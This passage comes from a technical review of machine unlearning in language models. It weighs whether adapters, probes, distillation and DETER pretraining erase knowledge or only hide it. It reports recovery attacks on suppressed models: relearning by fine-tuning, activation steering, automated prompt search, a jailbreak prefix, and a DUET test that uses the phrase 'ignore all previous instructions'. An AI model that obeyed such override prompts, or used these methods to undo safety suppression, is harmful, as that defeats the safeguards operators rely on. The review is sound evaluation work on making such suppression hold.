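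The suppression could still weaken, because the adapter learned to correct W₀ and now has to correct Q(W₀). In the two-word example from the discussion of unloading, the frozen layer gave scores of (3, 1) and the adapter added (−3, 3), which made the refusal 98% likely. If rounding changes the frozen scores to (3.4, 0.7), the same adapter gives (0.4, 3.7) and the refusal is still 96% likely. A refusal that had led by only 0.5 would now trail by 0.2. The good results for merged adapters make it likely, but don't prove, that separate ones hold up. A poor result after merging would not have shown that a separate adapter fails.

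An operator can avoid this mismatch by quantising the model first and training the adapter on the rounded weights. *QLoRA* (2023) introduced this method and matched 16-bit fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks. *MAAT* (2026) applies the method to forgetting, but first teaches the model the target facts through the same adapter, so it doesn't test whether an adapter can suppress knowledge held in the quantised base.

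The riskiest choice is to train an adapter for a quantised base, then merge it and round again. The base weights already sit exactly on allowed values, so an update survives only if it exceeds half a step, as *EpiLoRA* (2026) notes. In the example, a change of 0.006 would always survive, but a change of 0.001 never would, though it would survive 9% of the time if the base weights were not already rounded. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) measured the loss for an adapter meant to repair a 4-bit model's general performance. Merging and rounding again preserved 34% of the update's effect in one attention matrix, 2% in a dense one and 18% in the model's final scores. Keeping the adapter separate took 42 megabytes and did not measurably slow generation. In *Scale-QLoRA* (2026), the same kind of merge lowered one 4-bit model's accuracy by up to 39 percentage points, and training that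 allowed for the later rounding removed the loss.

Merging an adapter into the base model can change its behaviour even at 16-bit precision. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared merged and separate versions of 51 adapted models. In only three did the two versions give the same answer on at least 99% of test prompts and have main scores within two percentage points of each other. Most of the score differences were small, but merging consistently weakened one method whose updates were small and spread out. Test results for a separate adapter may therefore not hold for the merged model that an operator ships.

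## Whether the suppressed answer is still in the model

If rounding a model's weights brings back a withheld answer, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. An answer that rounding doesn't bring back may be gone or just harder to reach. The frozen model still has the answer when the adapter is kept separate, but once the adapter is merged into the weights, researchers have to look at the model's activations to check whether the answer remains.

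### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. To build one, an experimenter runs the model on many inputs, records the activation vector h at some layer, and labels each input yes or no, for example by whether the person in the question was born in Paris. The experimenter then fits weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 when the label is yes and close to 0 when it is no. If the probe also predicts the labels of new inputs well, the activations contain information about the label.

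A successful probe doesn't prove that the model can use the information. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and the second is +1 for people born in Paris and −1 for everyone else. A probe with w = (0, 5) and b = 0 identifies who was born in Paris with 99% confidence. But if the later layers use only the first number, the second has no effect on the model's answers. A probe can also predict some birthplaces that the model never stored. If people with French-sounding names are mostly labeled "Paris", the probe can learn that pattern from its training labels.

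A probe can fail even when the information is present. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) stand for Paris, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) stand for Lyon. A linear probe fails because no straight line separates the Paris points from the Lyon points, but a classifier that multiplies the two numbers can tell them apart, since the product is 1 for Paris and −1 for Lyon.

Showing that a model can still use a piece of knowledge requires a different test, in which the experimenter changes the input or the weights and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. This is easiest in small artificial systems, where the experimenter knows every fact the model could have learned.

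### Behaviour changes fast and representations slowly

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial language called the Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each text is generated from one of 24 hidden symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, more rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are 16 visible tokens. In the main experiment, any of six interchangeable pairs can replace a symbol at each level. This allows 24 × 6¹⁵ texts, about 11 trillion, which is too many for a small model to memorise.

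They trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this language for a million steps. They then continued training the model's own weights, not a low-rank adapter, on texts that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. No term in the loss directly penalised the deleted rules, so, as in LUNE, the unwanted outputs became less likely only because others became more likely.

The researchers tracked the model's behaviour by measuring how often the texts it generated used a deleted rule, which was half the time at the start. They tracked its representations by replacing a pair in the input with a deleted pair of the same meaning and measuring how similar the activations remained. A similarity of 1 meant that the model treated the two pairs as interchangeable. They also trained a linear probe to read the hidden symbol, using only texts with the remaining rules, and tested it on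 texts with deleted ones, so the probe could not learn the deleted rules from its own training.

Another test measured whether the model could still use the deleted rules. The model read texts full of these rules and had to predict a last token that followed the remaining rules. It could do this well only if it still understood the deleted rules in the earlier text.

The model soon stopped writing the deleted rules almost entirely. For a long time afterwards, the similarity score stayed close to 1 and the model predicted the last token nearly as well as theoretically possible, so it could still process the deleted rules when they appeared in its input. Both measures got worse only after orders of magnitude more training, and at about the same time. The prediction test makes this stronger evidence that the rules were still in the model than a probe alone could give.

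Luo and colleagues explain the delay by the difference between steady and random changes to the weights. Their optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if all the steps go the same way, but only about η√t if their directions are random. With η = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, these distances are 1 and 0.01. The number of steps it takes to cover a fixed distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for steady movement and 1/η² for random movement. In their explanation, steady movement causes the suppression and random movement causes the loss of representations, so tripling the learning rate should make the suppression three times as fast and the loss nine times as fast. Luo and colleagues trained at three learning rates, and the results matched both predictions.

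### Bounded suppression

They also tested whether continuing to suppress unwanted tokens was what eventually degraded the representations. In a variant called bounded suppression, the loss works like a margin loss and ignores a wrong token once its logit is more than 8 below the highest logit. A gap of 8 makes the token about 3,000 times less likely than the most likely token.

With this limit, the use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the activations and the probe's accuracy changed on the same schedule as before. The slow loss of hidden knowledge therefore came from random movement of the weights, not from continued suppression. This suggests that capping the training loss does little to preserve or remove that knowledge. However, the experiment had no gradient ascent term, which pushes much harder against an answer and might damage representations directly.

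Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values preserved the knowledge. With a strong enough pull, the probe's accuracy stayed close to 1 throughout, and the model still rarely wrote the deleted rules. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, made the representations disappear sooner.

With an adapter, weight decay would probably have the opposite effect. It shrinks A and B, which brings the combined weights closer to the frozen ones, much like the pull that preserved the knowledge. If so, adapters trained with weight decay are especially likely to suppress knowledge without erasing it. Luo and colleagues did not test this.

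The delay also appeared in natural language, but on a shorter scale. A bilingual model trained further on English alone stopped writing French well before step 100, but its activations began to lose the difference between coherent and shuffled French only after about step 100. Two Qwen2.5-Coder models trained to prefer particular code formatting showed a similar delay only in some cases.

### A feature hidden behind a threshold

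Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used an even simpler network, with no language model or low-rank adapter. They first trained it to compress 16 numbers into four and reconstruct all 16 from those four. Each of the 16 numbers represents a feature that is present 10% of the time. They then trained the network to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while still reconstructing the others.

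The network computes its output for B as

output = max(0, u·h + b)

where h is the compressed vector, u is a row of four weights and b is the bias. Suppose u·h is 0.5 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. With a bias of 0, the outputs are 0.5 and 0.1, so they reveal whether B is there. With a bias of −0.6, both sums are negative and both outputs are 0. The network still computes the difference, but the threshold hides it.

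To measure detection, they used the chance that a random input with B gets a higher score than a random input without it, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 30 networks that had learned their own compression, which they then froze, the averages were:

| State of the network | Detection of B |
|---|---|
| Before suppression | 0.795 |
| After suppression | 0.540 |
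| After restoring B's old bias | 0.658 |
| After restoring B's old bias and weights | 0.795 |

The full recovery in the last row was inevitable, because the compression was frozen and training could change only the bias and the four weights that affect B's output. Restoring them all is like unloading an adapter. The partial recovery from restoring the bias alone is more informative, because the weights were still those that suppression had produced. But restoring the bias also required a saved copy of the old one, which an outsider would not usually have.

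Some apparent recoveries were false. In 100 other networks, Samanta and colleagues made B share a direction with another feature, A, so that the two pushed the compressed vector in opposite ways. Restoring the bias raised detection from 0.505 to 0.815. Replacing the threshold with an absolute value also made B's output much larger, but detection fell to 0.159 because the output was larger when B was absent than when it was present. Recovery tests on language models need the same check, because a change that makes a model mention Hogwarts more often is evidence of recovered knowledge only if the model doesn't also mention Hogwarts when asked about other schools.

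The result was different when the compression could change too. Some information about B survived, but in a form too fragile to be of much use. In 30 networks with this shared direction, training the compression at the same rate as the output left the old bias useless, with detection at 0.501. A linear probe on the compressed vector fell from 0.867 to 0.511, which on its own would suggest deletion, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees still scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the vector lowered the decision-tree probe's score to 0.502.

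Most of this weakening did not depend on suppressing B. Training only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B's output, lowered the linear probe's score to 0.508 and the flexible one's to 0.718. B's contribution to the compressed vector disturbs the other outputs without helping to predict them, so training shrinks it. By analogy, the retention term in an unlearning loss might cause some of the erasure. But B was statistically independent of the other features, whereas a fact about a person is usually related to much else that the model should keep.

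An adapter falls between the two cases. It leaves the original weights frozen, but in an early layer it changes the activations that later layers receive. Only an adapter on the final output layer would closely resemble the network with frozen compression.

### Agreement between activations as a sign of knowledge

Researchers can't restore the few numbers that hide a fact in a large language model, because they don't know which numbers those are. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than JensUn++, instead examines whether questions about the same subject change the activations in the same way.

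One test compares the model's activations on a question such as "Where did Harry Potter go to school?" with its activations on the same question with another name in place of Harry Potter. Subtracting the second set from the first removes most of what the questions have in common, such as their grammar. The test then averages these differences within small batches of questions, scales each average to length 1, and measures how far apart the resulting directions are. For two such vectors whose cosine is c, the squared distance is 2 − 2c, which is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are 60 degrees apart and 2 if they are perpendicular. The hypothesis is that a known subject gives similar directions and an unknown one gives scattered directions.

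The scatter was larger for TOFU's invented writers than for Harry Potter in all ten models tested from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The average gap in squared distance was 1.2, on a scale from about 0 to 2. A classifier given several such measures also separated the two subjects correctly in models it had not been trained on.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the 96 Harry Potter questions concern a single fictional world, while the 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five writers, since each writer has only 20. Replacing the same name repeatedly would push the activations in similar directions even if the model knew nothing about the person, and replacing different names would push them in different directions even if the model knew all the writers well. Star Wars, which Peleg and colleagues added as another known subject, is also a single fictional world and has the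 same advantage. A better control would be 100 questions about one invented person, asked before and after the model had learned the answers.

They then used five methods to suppress knowledge of Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They do not present these experiments as tests of low-rank adapters. They then tried to recover the knowledge in four ways and checked whether the scatter predicted how much they recovered. A positive correlation means that they recovered more from models with more scatter.

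| Recovery test | Access needed | Measure of scatter | Correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Queries only | Distance between batch directions | −0.51 |
| Automated search for a prompt | The model's weights | Spread of the raw activations | +0.45 |
| Steering | Control of the activations | Spread of the differences | +0.48 |
| Detecting training data | Output probabilities | None was reliable | – |

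Because the sign changes, an auditor can't assume that more scatter is always safer. Peleg and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt work best when the knowledge lies in one clear direction, while a search or a steering attack benefits from having more directions to try, but they say they have not tested this explanation. Each correlation also accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank. Examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing from any model, so the first correlation is based on ranking models that barely differed on that measure.

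The comparison of suppression methods also casts doubt on the idea that low scatter means knowledge is easy to recover. On Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent removed all measured overlap with the forgotten answers but left the scatter almost as it was in the original model. RMU, which trains the activations towards a random direction, changed the scatter more. If low scatter meant easy recovery, gradient ascent should have been the weaker method, but it was the only one under which steering performed close to chance on all three models. Perhaps it had damaged the models so badly that little was left for steering to recover. The automated search recovered nothing from Llama-3-8B whatever the suppression method, so for that search the choice of model mattered more than the choice of loss.

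Peleg and colleagues also compared their measures with earlier ones that require a copy of the model from before suppression. Their measures correlated more strongly with recovery from prompt examples (0.57 versus 0.38, ignoring sign), about equally with recovery from steering (0.45 versus 0.43) and slightly less with recovery from the automated search (0.32 versus 0.37). Their main practical advantage is that an auditor needs only the suppressed model. They seem promising for screening, but auditors can't yet use them to certify that a model has lost anything.

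### KIF's claim to reach the knowledge itself

The Knowledge Immunization Framework (KIF) trains a low-rank adapter. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) claim that it achieves "true erasure" while other methods only hide the answers. They tried to suppress knowledge of 11 musical acts, including Beyoncé and Queen, in 4-bit models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

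To find each subject's "signature", KIF takes the average activation on prompts about the subject, subtracts the average of artificial activations made with random noise, and scales the result to length 1. It then attaches a small module, called a capsule, which removes the part of an activation along the signature, much as NSRU's projection removes protected directions. A gate applies the capsule fully only when that part is unusually large.

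The signature may not be specific to Beyoncé. Comparing prompts about her with random noise could pick out anything those prompts share, such as being in English or being about a singer. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Comparing the Beyoncé prompts with prompts about other singers would have been a stricter test.

The capsules are temporary. Whenever one is triggered, KIF records the refusal that the model gives with the capsule and the factual answer that it gives without it. A rank-4 adapter on the attention layers then trains on these pairs. Its loss has five terms, which do the following:

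- prefer the refusal to the factual answer, as in DPO
- lower the probability of the factual answer's tokens
- lower the probability of the subject's name within refusals
- keep predictions on harmless prompts close to the original ones
- limit changes to weights that matter for other tasks

None of these terms includes the signature or any activation. The capsules help choose and write the training examples, but the adapter learns from text, as the other refusal adapters do. This weakens the claim that KIF works because it targets representations rather than outputs.

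The main test of erasure also measures output rather than activations. It records how often the model names the subject and how likely the name is early in the reply, relative to the original model. The training loss directly lowers the name's probability. Mahmood and colleagues call the result true erasure if the model names the subject on at most 5% of prompts and the name has become less likely by any amount. Four of the nine models met this standard. The naming rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model was tested on only 30 prompts. Even a model that never named the subject in 30 prompts could have a true naming rate of almost 10%.

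The paper doesn't apply its definition of true erasure consistently. Without the penalty on the name, an 8-billion-parameter Llama named the subject on 3.33% of prompts, and the name's early probability was 0.275 times its original value. Without the penalty on the factual answer, the figures were zero and 0.098. Both versions meet the definition, but the paper labels one unstable and the other obfuscation.

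KIF's best result is on TOFU. With Llama-2-7B and the 10% forget set, it reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.45 for the next best method, and kept utility at the original 0.62. By this measure, the adapted model was almost indistinguishable from one that had never learned about the writers in the forget set. This goes well beyond teaching a model to refuse, but it comes from a single run, and the truth ratio behind the score measures only output probabilities.

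A revised version of the paper, which renames the method ERUF, gives more direct evidence from a test of the capsules' gate. The test uses Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, to measure how clearly the signature still separates the subject's activations.

| Gate setting and run | Name's early probability, relative to original | Separation before and after | Paper's label |
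|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, first run | 10.40 | 0.817 → 0.572 | Instability |
| Conservative, second run | 1.96 | 0.817 → 0.680 | Obfuscation |
| Default, first run | 0.062 | 0.817 → 0.595 | True erasure |
| Default, second run | 0.057 | 0.819 → 0.672 | True erasure |

In the default runs, the name became about 16 times less likely, but the internal separation fell by only 27% and 18%. If the activations follow normal distributions with equal spread, a classifier using the signature would rank a pair of examples correctly about 72% of the time before training and 66% to 68% afterwards. The signature was not a very good detector even before training, but most of the separation remained. The largest drop in separation came in a run the paper labels a failure, so the labels evidently don't reflect what happens inside the model.

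Other results point to suppression. On nine kinds of question, including reworded, indirect and multilingual ones, the share of replies that named the subject fell from 53.1% to 5.7%. The total probability on words linked to the subject fell much less, from 0.056 to 0.029. Over the first 30 tokens of a reply, a similar measure fell by 31%, while the name's early probability fell by about 94% in the default runs. If the prompts are comparable, the adapter mainly changed how replies begin. In NSRU's ablation, an adapter trained on refusals without a loss term penalizing the old answer had the same weakness.

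KIF is therefore a fairly effective way to stop a model talking about a person, but the results don't show that it erases what the model knows about them. Mahmood and colleagues themselves warn that someone may be able to recover the knowledge by fine-tuning the model.

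## Whether further training brings the answer back

Anyone with the weights of a suppressed model can train it on the suppressed subject and see whether the answers return. With enough training they nearly always will, because a model can also learn a subject from scratch. Relearning tests therefore measure how much training this takes, ideally compared with how much a model that never had the knowledge needs.

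### Reading a relearning curve

Suppose a model answered 80% of the questions on some subject before suppression. An experimenter trains the suppressed model on new examples from that subject, tests it on other questions, and does the same with a model that nobody ever taught the subject. The results might look like this:

| Training examples | Suppressed model | Model never taught the subject |
|---|---|---|
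| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 60% | 9% |
| 100 | 78% | 25% |
| 500 | 80% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 80% |

An experimenter can give both models the same amount of training and compare their gains. After 20 examples, the first model gains 55 percentage points and the second gains 4. The experimenter can also set a target score and compare how much training each model needs to reach it. The first model reaches 60% after 20 examples, while the second needs 500, or 25 times as many. Twenty examples taught the second model almost nothing, so most of what the first model gained must already have been in its weights.

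The last column is needed to interpret the jump from 5% to 60%. If the untaught model also reached 60% after 20 examples, the subject would be easy to learn, and the jump would not be evidence of hidden knowledge.

The test questions also need to differ from the training examples, or both models could memorise the answers. TOFU suits this kind of test because the writers it describes are fictional, so learning where one writer was born reveals nothing about another's parents.

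### The same outputs but faster relearning

A model trained to suppress a skill can give all the same answers as a model that never learned it, and still relearn the skill faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained one model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the difference was close to zero. They ran the same experiment with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

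Next, they trained the models on the unwanted material for 500 steps. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, at every learning rate they tried. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same English-only predictions, was about as slow as the English-only model. All three models had produced nearly identical outputs before this training, so the difference must have come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights.

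This limits what TOFU's forget quality can show, because a model can match KIF's score of 0.99, or meet a much stricter standard, and still retain the knowledge.

### Single and repeated requests to forget

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) sorted the effects of suppression into four outcomes, based on whether the forgotten material came back after relearning and whether the suppression had damaged other abilities. Most of their experiments suppressed arXiv abstracts and GitHub code in Yi-6B, and mathematics problems in Qwen2.5-7B. They used gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without a retention term, and training on random labels. Some models received a single request to forget, and others received between 6 and 100 in succession. They then briefly trained each model on as much data as the forget set contained.

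They also compared each layer's activations or weights before and after, in four ways:

- PCA similarity takes the direction in which a layer's activations vary most and measures the cosine between its old and new positions. A value of 1 means that the direction has not changed.
- PCA shift measures how far the average activation has moved in the plane of the original model's two main directions.
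- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs the layer treats as alike. It is 1 if the pattern is unchanged and 0 if nothing of it remains.
- Fisher information, which LoKU also uses, measures how strongly each weight affects the predictions.

The mean PCA distance summarises the shifts by averaging their lengths across layers. If the average activation moves by (3, 4) in one layer and (0, 1) in another, the distances are 5 and 1 and the mean is 3.

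The table gives an example of each outcome on Yi-6B. Each cell lists the values for the original, suppressed and relearned models, in that order. The last column omits the original model, whose distance is zero.

| Outcome | Suppression | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Mean PCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, little damage | One request, gradient ascent + KL | 78.9, 66.2, about 77 | 65.5, 52.7, about 65 | – |
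| Reversible, damaging | 100 requests, gradient ascent, low learning rate | 78.9, 9.1, 80.0 | 65.5, 6.2, 65.0 | 11.5, 1.4 |
| Irreversible, damaging | 100 requests, gradient ascent, six times that rate | 78.9, 0.0, 2.1 | 65.5, 0.0, 1.8 | 133.2, 104.6 |
| Irreversible, little damage | 50 requests, gradient ascent on selected weights | 78.9, 27.8, 31.5 | 65.5, 51.4, 53.5 | 26.0, 24.6 |

After a single request, PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer, so the suppression had hardly changed the activations. After 100 requests at the high learning rate, both fell sharply and did not recover. The number of requests alone could determine whether relearning restored accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B, with the learning rate held fixed, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 80.1% to zero after either 6 or 100 requests. Relearning restored it to 77.8% after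 6 requests but left it at zero after 100.

The phrase "little damage" understates the loss in retain accuracy. Xu and colleagues report that single requests lowered it by only 2% to 5%, but in their table it fell by up to 16 percentage points with plain gradient ascent. They acknowledge that exact thresholds between the outcomes are hard to set.

They suggest that the mean PCA distance can predict, before any relearning, whether a model will recover. The prediction holds in the table but fails when the suppression method changes. In one Llama-3-8B model, gradient ascent gave a distance of 2.56, and relearning restored forget accuracy to 77.2%. NPO at a higher learning rate gave a smaller distance, 1.26, yet accuracy recovered to only 43.6%.

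### How much data it took

Xu and colleagues tested one model whose accuracy on the forget set had fallen to zero after 100 requests. They varied the kind of relearning data and its amount, measured as a share of the forget set's size.

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
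| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on a tenth of the forget set restored most of the accuracy, and even training on unrelated text eventually restored a good deal of it. Because unrelated text can't teach a model the contents of particular abstracts, this recovery seems to be good evidence that the knowledge had survived. But this model was broken in general, and much of the recovery may have been the return of its ordinary ability to predict English and code.

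Comparison with a model that was never taught the forget set would help to separate recovered knowledge from new learning, but Xu and colleagues define recovery relative to the original model. At least some of their relearning was probably new learning. In one run, NPO with a KL penalty had barely suppressed anything, leaving forget accuracy at 77.6%. Relearning on the forget set raised it to 83.8%, almost five points above the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that suppression may have reorganised the model's knowledge in a useful way. A simpler explanation is that the model got better at predicting these texts because it had just trained on them again. For a model as badly damaged as the one in the table, the fairest comparison would be an untaught model put through the same gradient ascent.

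The fourth outcome, lasting removal with little other damage, also depended on a weaker test. Xu and colleagues retrained those models only on retained or unrelated text, and the table shows how much less effective this is than retraining on the forget set. They did not observe this outcome in their main experiments, and they call it only "seemingly irreversible".

### Relearning after an adapter has done the suppressing

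These experiments apparently changed the models' own weights without using adapters. A few others have tested adapters directly, but they don't cover every question an operator would have.

Yin and colleagues provide the closest test of a margin loss. They trained each of their suppressed TOFU models on 20 forget examples, then tested it on other forget questions. The models recovered substantially, whichever of the 14 suppression methods had been used. The true answer returned more easily the further its margin had stayed above its margin in a model not trained on the writers. Applying their own margin loss through a low-rank adapter before this retraining lowered the average overlap with the true answers afterward from 0.41 to 0.18, measured by ROUGE-L.

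In the BLADE experiments, a model that had never seen the forgotten writers scored 0.383 on one TOFU set. The tests differ, but 0.41 may not be far above what a model would score without having learned the answers, and 0.18 is probably well below it. The margins also suggest that the adapter suppresses the true answer below the level of a model that never learned it. On the smallest model, the adapter pushed the true answer's margin an average of 30.8 natural-log units below the untaught model's, a factor of about 24 trillion. So although the adapter makes the answer much harder to bring back with 20 examples, it doesn't do so by making the model resemble one that never learned it.

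Adapters trained to refuse harmful requests have done worse. INSEP gave almost no protection against 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, as noted earlier.

The adapter's rank seems to matter little. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) repeated suppression and relearning with adapters of rank 8, 16, 32 and 64, using four losses. In every case, most of the change fell on the main directions of the model's activations, and those directions also recovered most. Training all the weights gave the same pattern. *RepSelect* (2026), whose method selects which parts of the representation to change to resist relearning, also reports stable results across ranks. In its tests on behavioural tendencies, competing methods had almost no resistance to relearning, even when they had suppressed the behaviour about as selectively as RepSelect did.

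Higher rank can strengthen the suppression. In *Recover-to-Forget* (2025), raising the rank from 2 to 16 improved forgetting on all four datasets, and LUNE showed a similar trend. But stronger initial suppression doesn't imply slower relearning. Rank is also unreliable protection because if an operator merges a rank-16 product BA into the weights, adding the rank-16 product −BA cancels it exactly. A small adapter that undoes the suppression therefore always exists, whatever the loss, but how quickly training finds something like it has to be measured.

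*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) proposes a standard test for adapter-trained suppression. For every model, the attacker gets 50 of the documents the model was meant to forget and uses them to train a rank-16 adapter on the same matrices as the suppression adapter. The test is meant to rank suppression methods, and a stronger attack would recover more from all of them.

No published study seems to compare relearning before and after merging the same suppressing adapter into the model. Merging should make little difference to the training itself, because the two versions compute the same outputs apart from rounding. There also seems to be no study that takes an adapter trained to refuse, trains it further, and compares the data needed to bring the answers back with the data needed to teach them to a model that never learned them.

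### Distilling the suppressed model into a new one

Distillation, which trains one model to copy another's predictions, may avoid passing hidden knowledge to the new model. Lee and colleagues' third model started from random weights and learned only from another model's outputs, and it was slow to relearn that knowledge. Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models.

In practice no untaught model is available to copy, so Lee and colleagues copied suppressed ones. They suppressed either Korean or multiplication and division, using one of three methods: gradient ascent plus retain training, a loss that maximises entropy, or RMU. They then trained a new model of the same design to match the suppressed model's predictions on unlabelled pretraining text. The new models relearned the suppressed ability much more slowly than the models they copied, and in some cases about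 as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

How much distillation helped depended on how well the first step had worked. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills to retain and 6.8% on the skills to forget, whereas the entropy loss left it with 80% and 1.3%. Distillation helped the RMU model less than the entropy-loss model.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which only partly randomises the suppressed model before distilling:

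new weight = (1 − α) × suppressed weight + αβ × random number

With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 mixed with a random number of 0.30 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.218. A larger α destroys more of the old weights, which makes relearning harder but means the model needs more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

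An operator could distill a new model, using the frozen model with its adapter loaded as the teacher, and release only the new model. An adapter trained only to refuse would not be enough, because distillation copies the teacher's predictions at every position in the training text. NSRU's ablation showed that refusal training alone leaves the predictions that follow the opening words of an old answer largely intact. If the training text contained those words, the new model could learn the rest of the answer from the teacher. Lee and colleagues did not test refusal adapters as teachers.

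The new model can't be switched back to its unsuppressed state because it has no separate adapter to remove. The operator would keep the original model on a private server for approved users.

### DETER: suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, suppress the knowledge during pretraining. They pretrained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web text, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier first ranked the documents by medical content, and they removed the top 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents.

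To measure resistance to retraining, they trained each finished model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as a model pretrained on all the data. They divided the number of tokens this took by the number needed by a model with filtering alone, which had seen little medical text because filtering removed 99% of the medical documents. A ratio well below 1 would suggest that the model has hidden medical knowledge. A ratio of 1 would mean that it learns medicine as slowly as the filtered model, and a ratio above 1 means that it learns more slowly.

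| Parameters | Filtering alone, tokens needed | DETER, tokens needed | DETER, ratio | RMU after filtering, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 | 1.34 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 | 1.43 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 | 1.40 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 | 1.47 |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, while RMU's stayed small. The difference seems to come from when the suppression was applied. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the same documents after pretraining the 521-million-parameter model, using a KL penalty to protect other text, the ratio was only 1.06.

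Initial loss was a poor guide to how well a model resisted further training. Before the medical training, the largest model's loss on PubMed text was 0.21 above the unfiltered model's with filtering alone, 4.05 above with RMU, and 8.04 above with DETER. Yet the RMU model needed only about 50,000 more tokens than the filtered model to catch up.

Plain gradient ascent also gave the best balance between resistance and general performance among seven suppression losses tested on the smallest model. The alternatives included one that stops once a token is no more likely than a random choice and one that maximises entropy. With adapters and finished models, by contrast, gradient ascent without a limit did the most damage. During pretraining, 50 ordinary steps follow each suppression step and can repair the damage.

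The absolute amounts of training are small. The attacker trained in steps of about 41,000 tokens, and the largest filtered model caught up after two or three steps, while the DETER model took about 51. Because the filtered model needed so few steps, the ratio of 20 is less precise than the reported decimals imply. The DETER model's 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of the number used in its pretraining, so DETER adds little to the training needed to teach the model medicine, at least at this scale. However, matching the PubMed loss did not fully restore medical question answering. At that point the 521-million-parameter DETER model still did worse than the filtered one on both medical and general questions.

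DETER uses about 2% more computation and between a third and a half more memory, because the suppression steps need their own optimiser statistics. The largest model's loss on general text was only 0.01 above that of the unfiltered model, but its loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 under filtering alone. The filter also discards a lot of useful text, since fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. The developer has to decide what to suppress before pretraining begins. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model once, and they don't claim that the trend would continue in larger models or hold for hazardous subjects.

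An adapter added to a finished model can't provide this kind of resistance while the base model is available, because removing the adapter takes no training tokens. With DETER, there is no unsuppressed base model to return to. If the developer keeps the original model private and releases only the merged one, removing the suppression takes some training. But the adapter still suppresses answers after pretraining, as in the RMU and gradient ascent runs, which added little resistance.

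### When users can only send queries

One can reply that most operators don't need any of this, because users who can only send prompts can't train the model.

Xu and colleagues offer some support for this reply. They tried to recover the forgotten material from a Yi-6B model that had processed 100 requests. Rewording the inputs, adding a jailbreak prefix and giving five examples from the forget set each left forget accuracy at or below 0.03%, while further training restored it to 78.2%. But gradient ascent had damaged this model so badly that no prompt could have recovered much from it, so the result is weak evidence about a suppressed model that still works.

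*DUET* (2026) trains a model to behave as if it always had an instruction to refuse questions about Harry Potter. It then tests the model by telling it to ignore all previous instructions.

| Model | Score on forgotten questions | Score after the prompt to ignore instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.99 | 40.59 |
| Original with an instruction to refuse | 4.52 | 37.62 |
| DUET | 5.98 | 7.27 |

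The prompt almost completely defeated the written instruction but hardly affected the trained refusal. An adapter on a private server has the same advantage over a written instruction. But this was a single, simple prompt, and a determined user would try others.

The reply therefore holds for an operator who offers no fine-tuning and keeps the weights secure. It doesn't hold for one who merges the adapter and later trains the model for some other purpose, since Xu and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning on even harmless, unrelated data can bring back suppressed knowledge. If the operator instead updates the frozen model and keeps the old adapter, the adapter is applied to weights it wasn't trained with, so its refusals need to be tested again.
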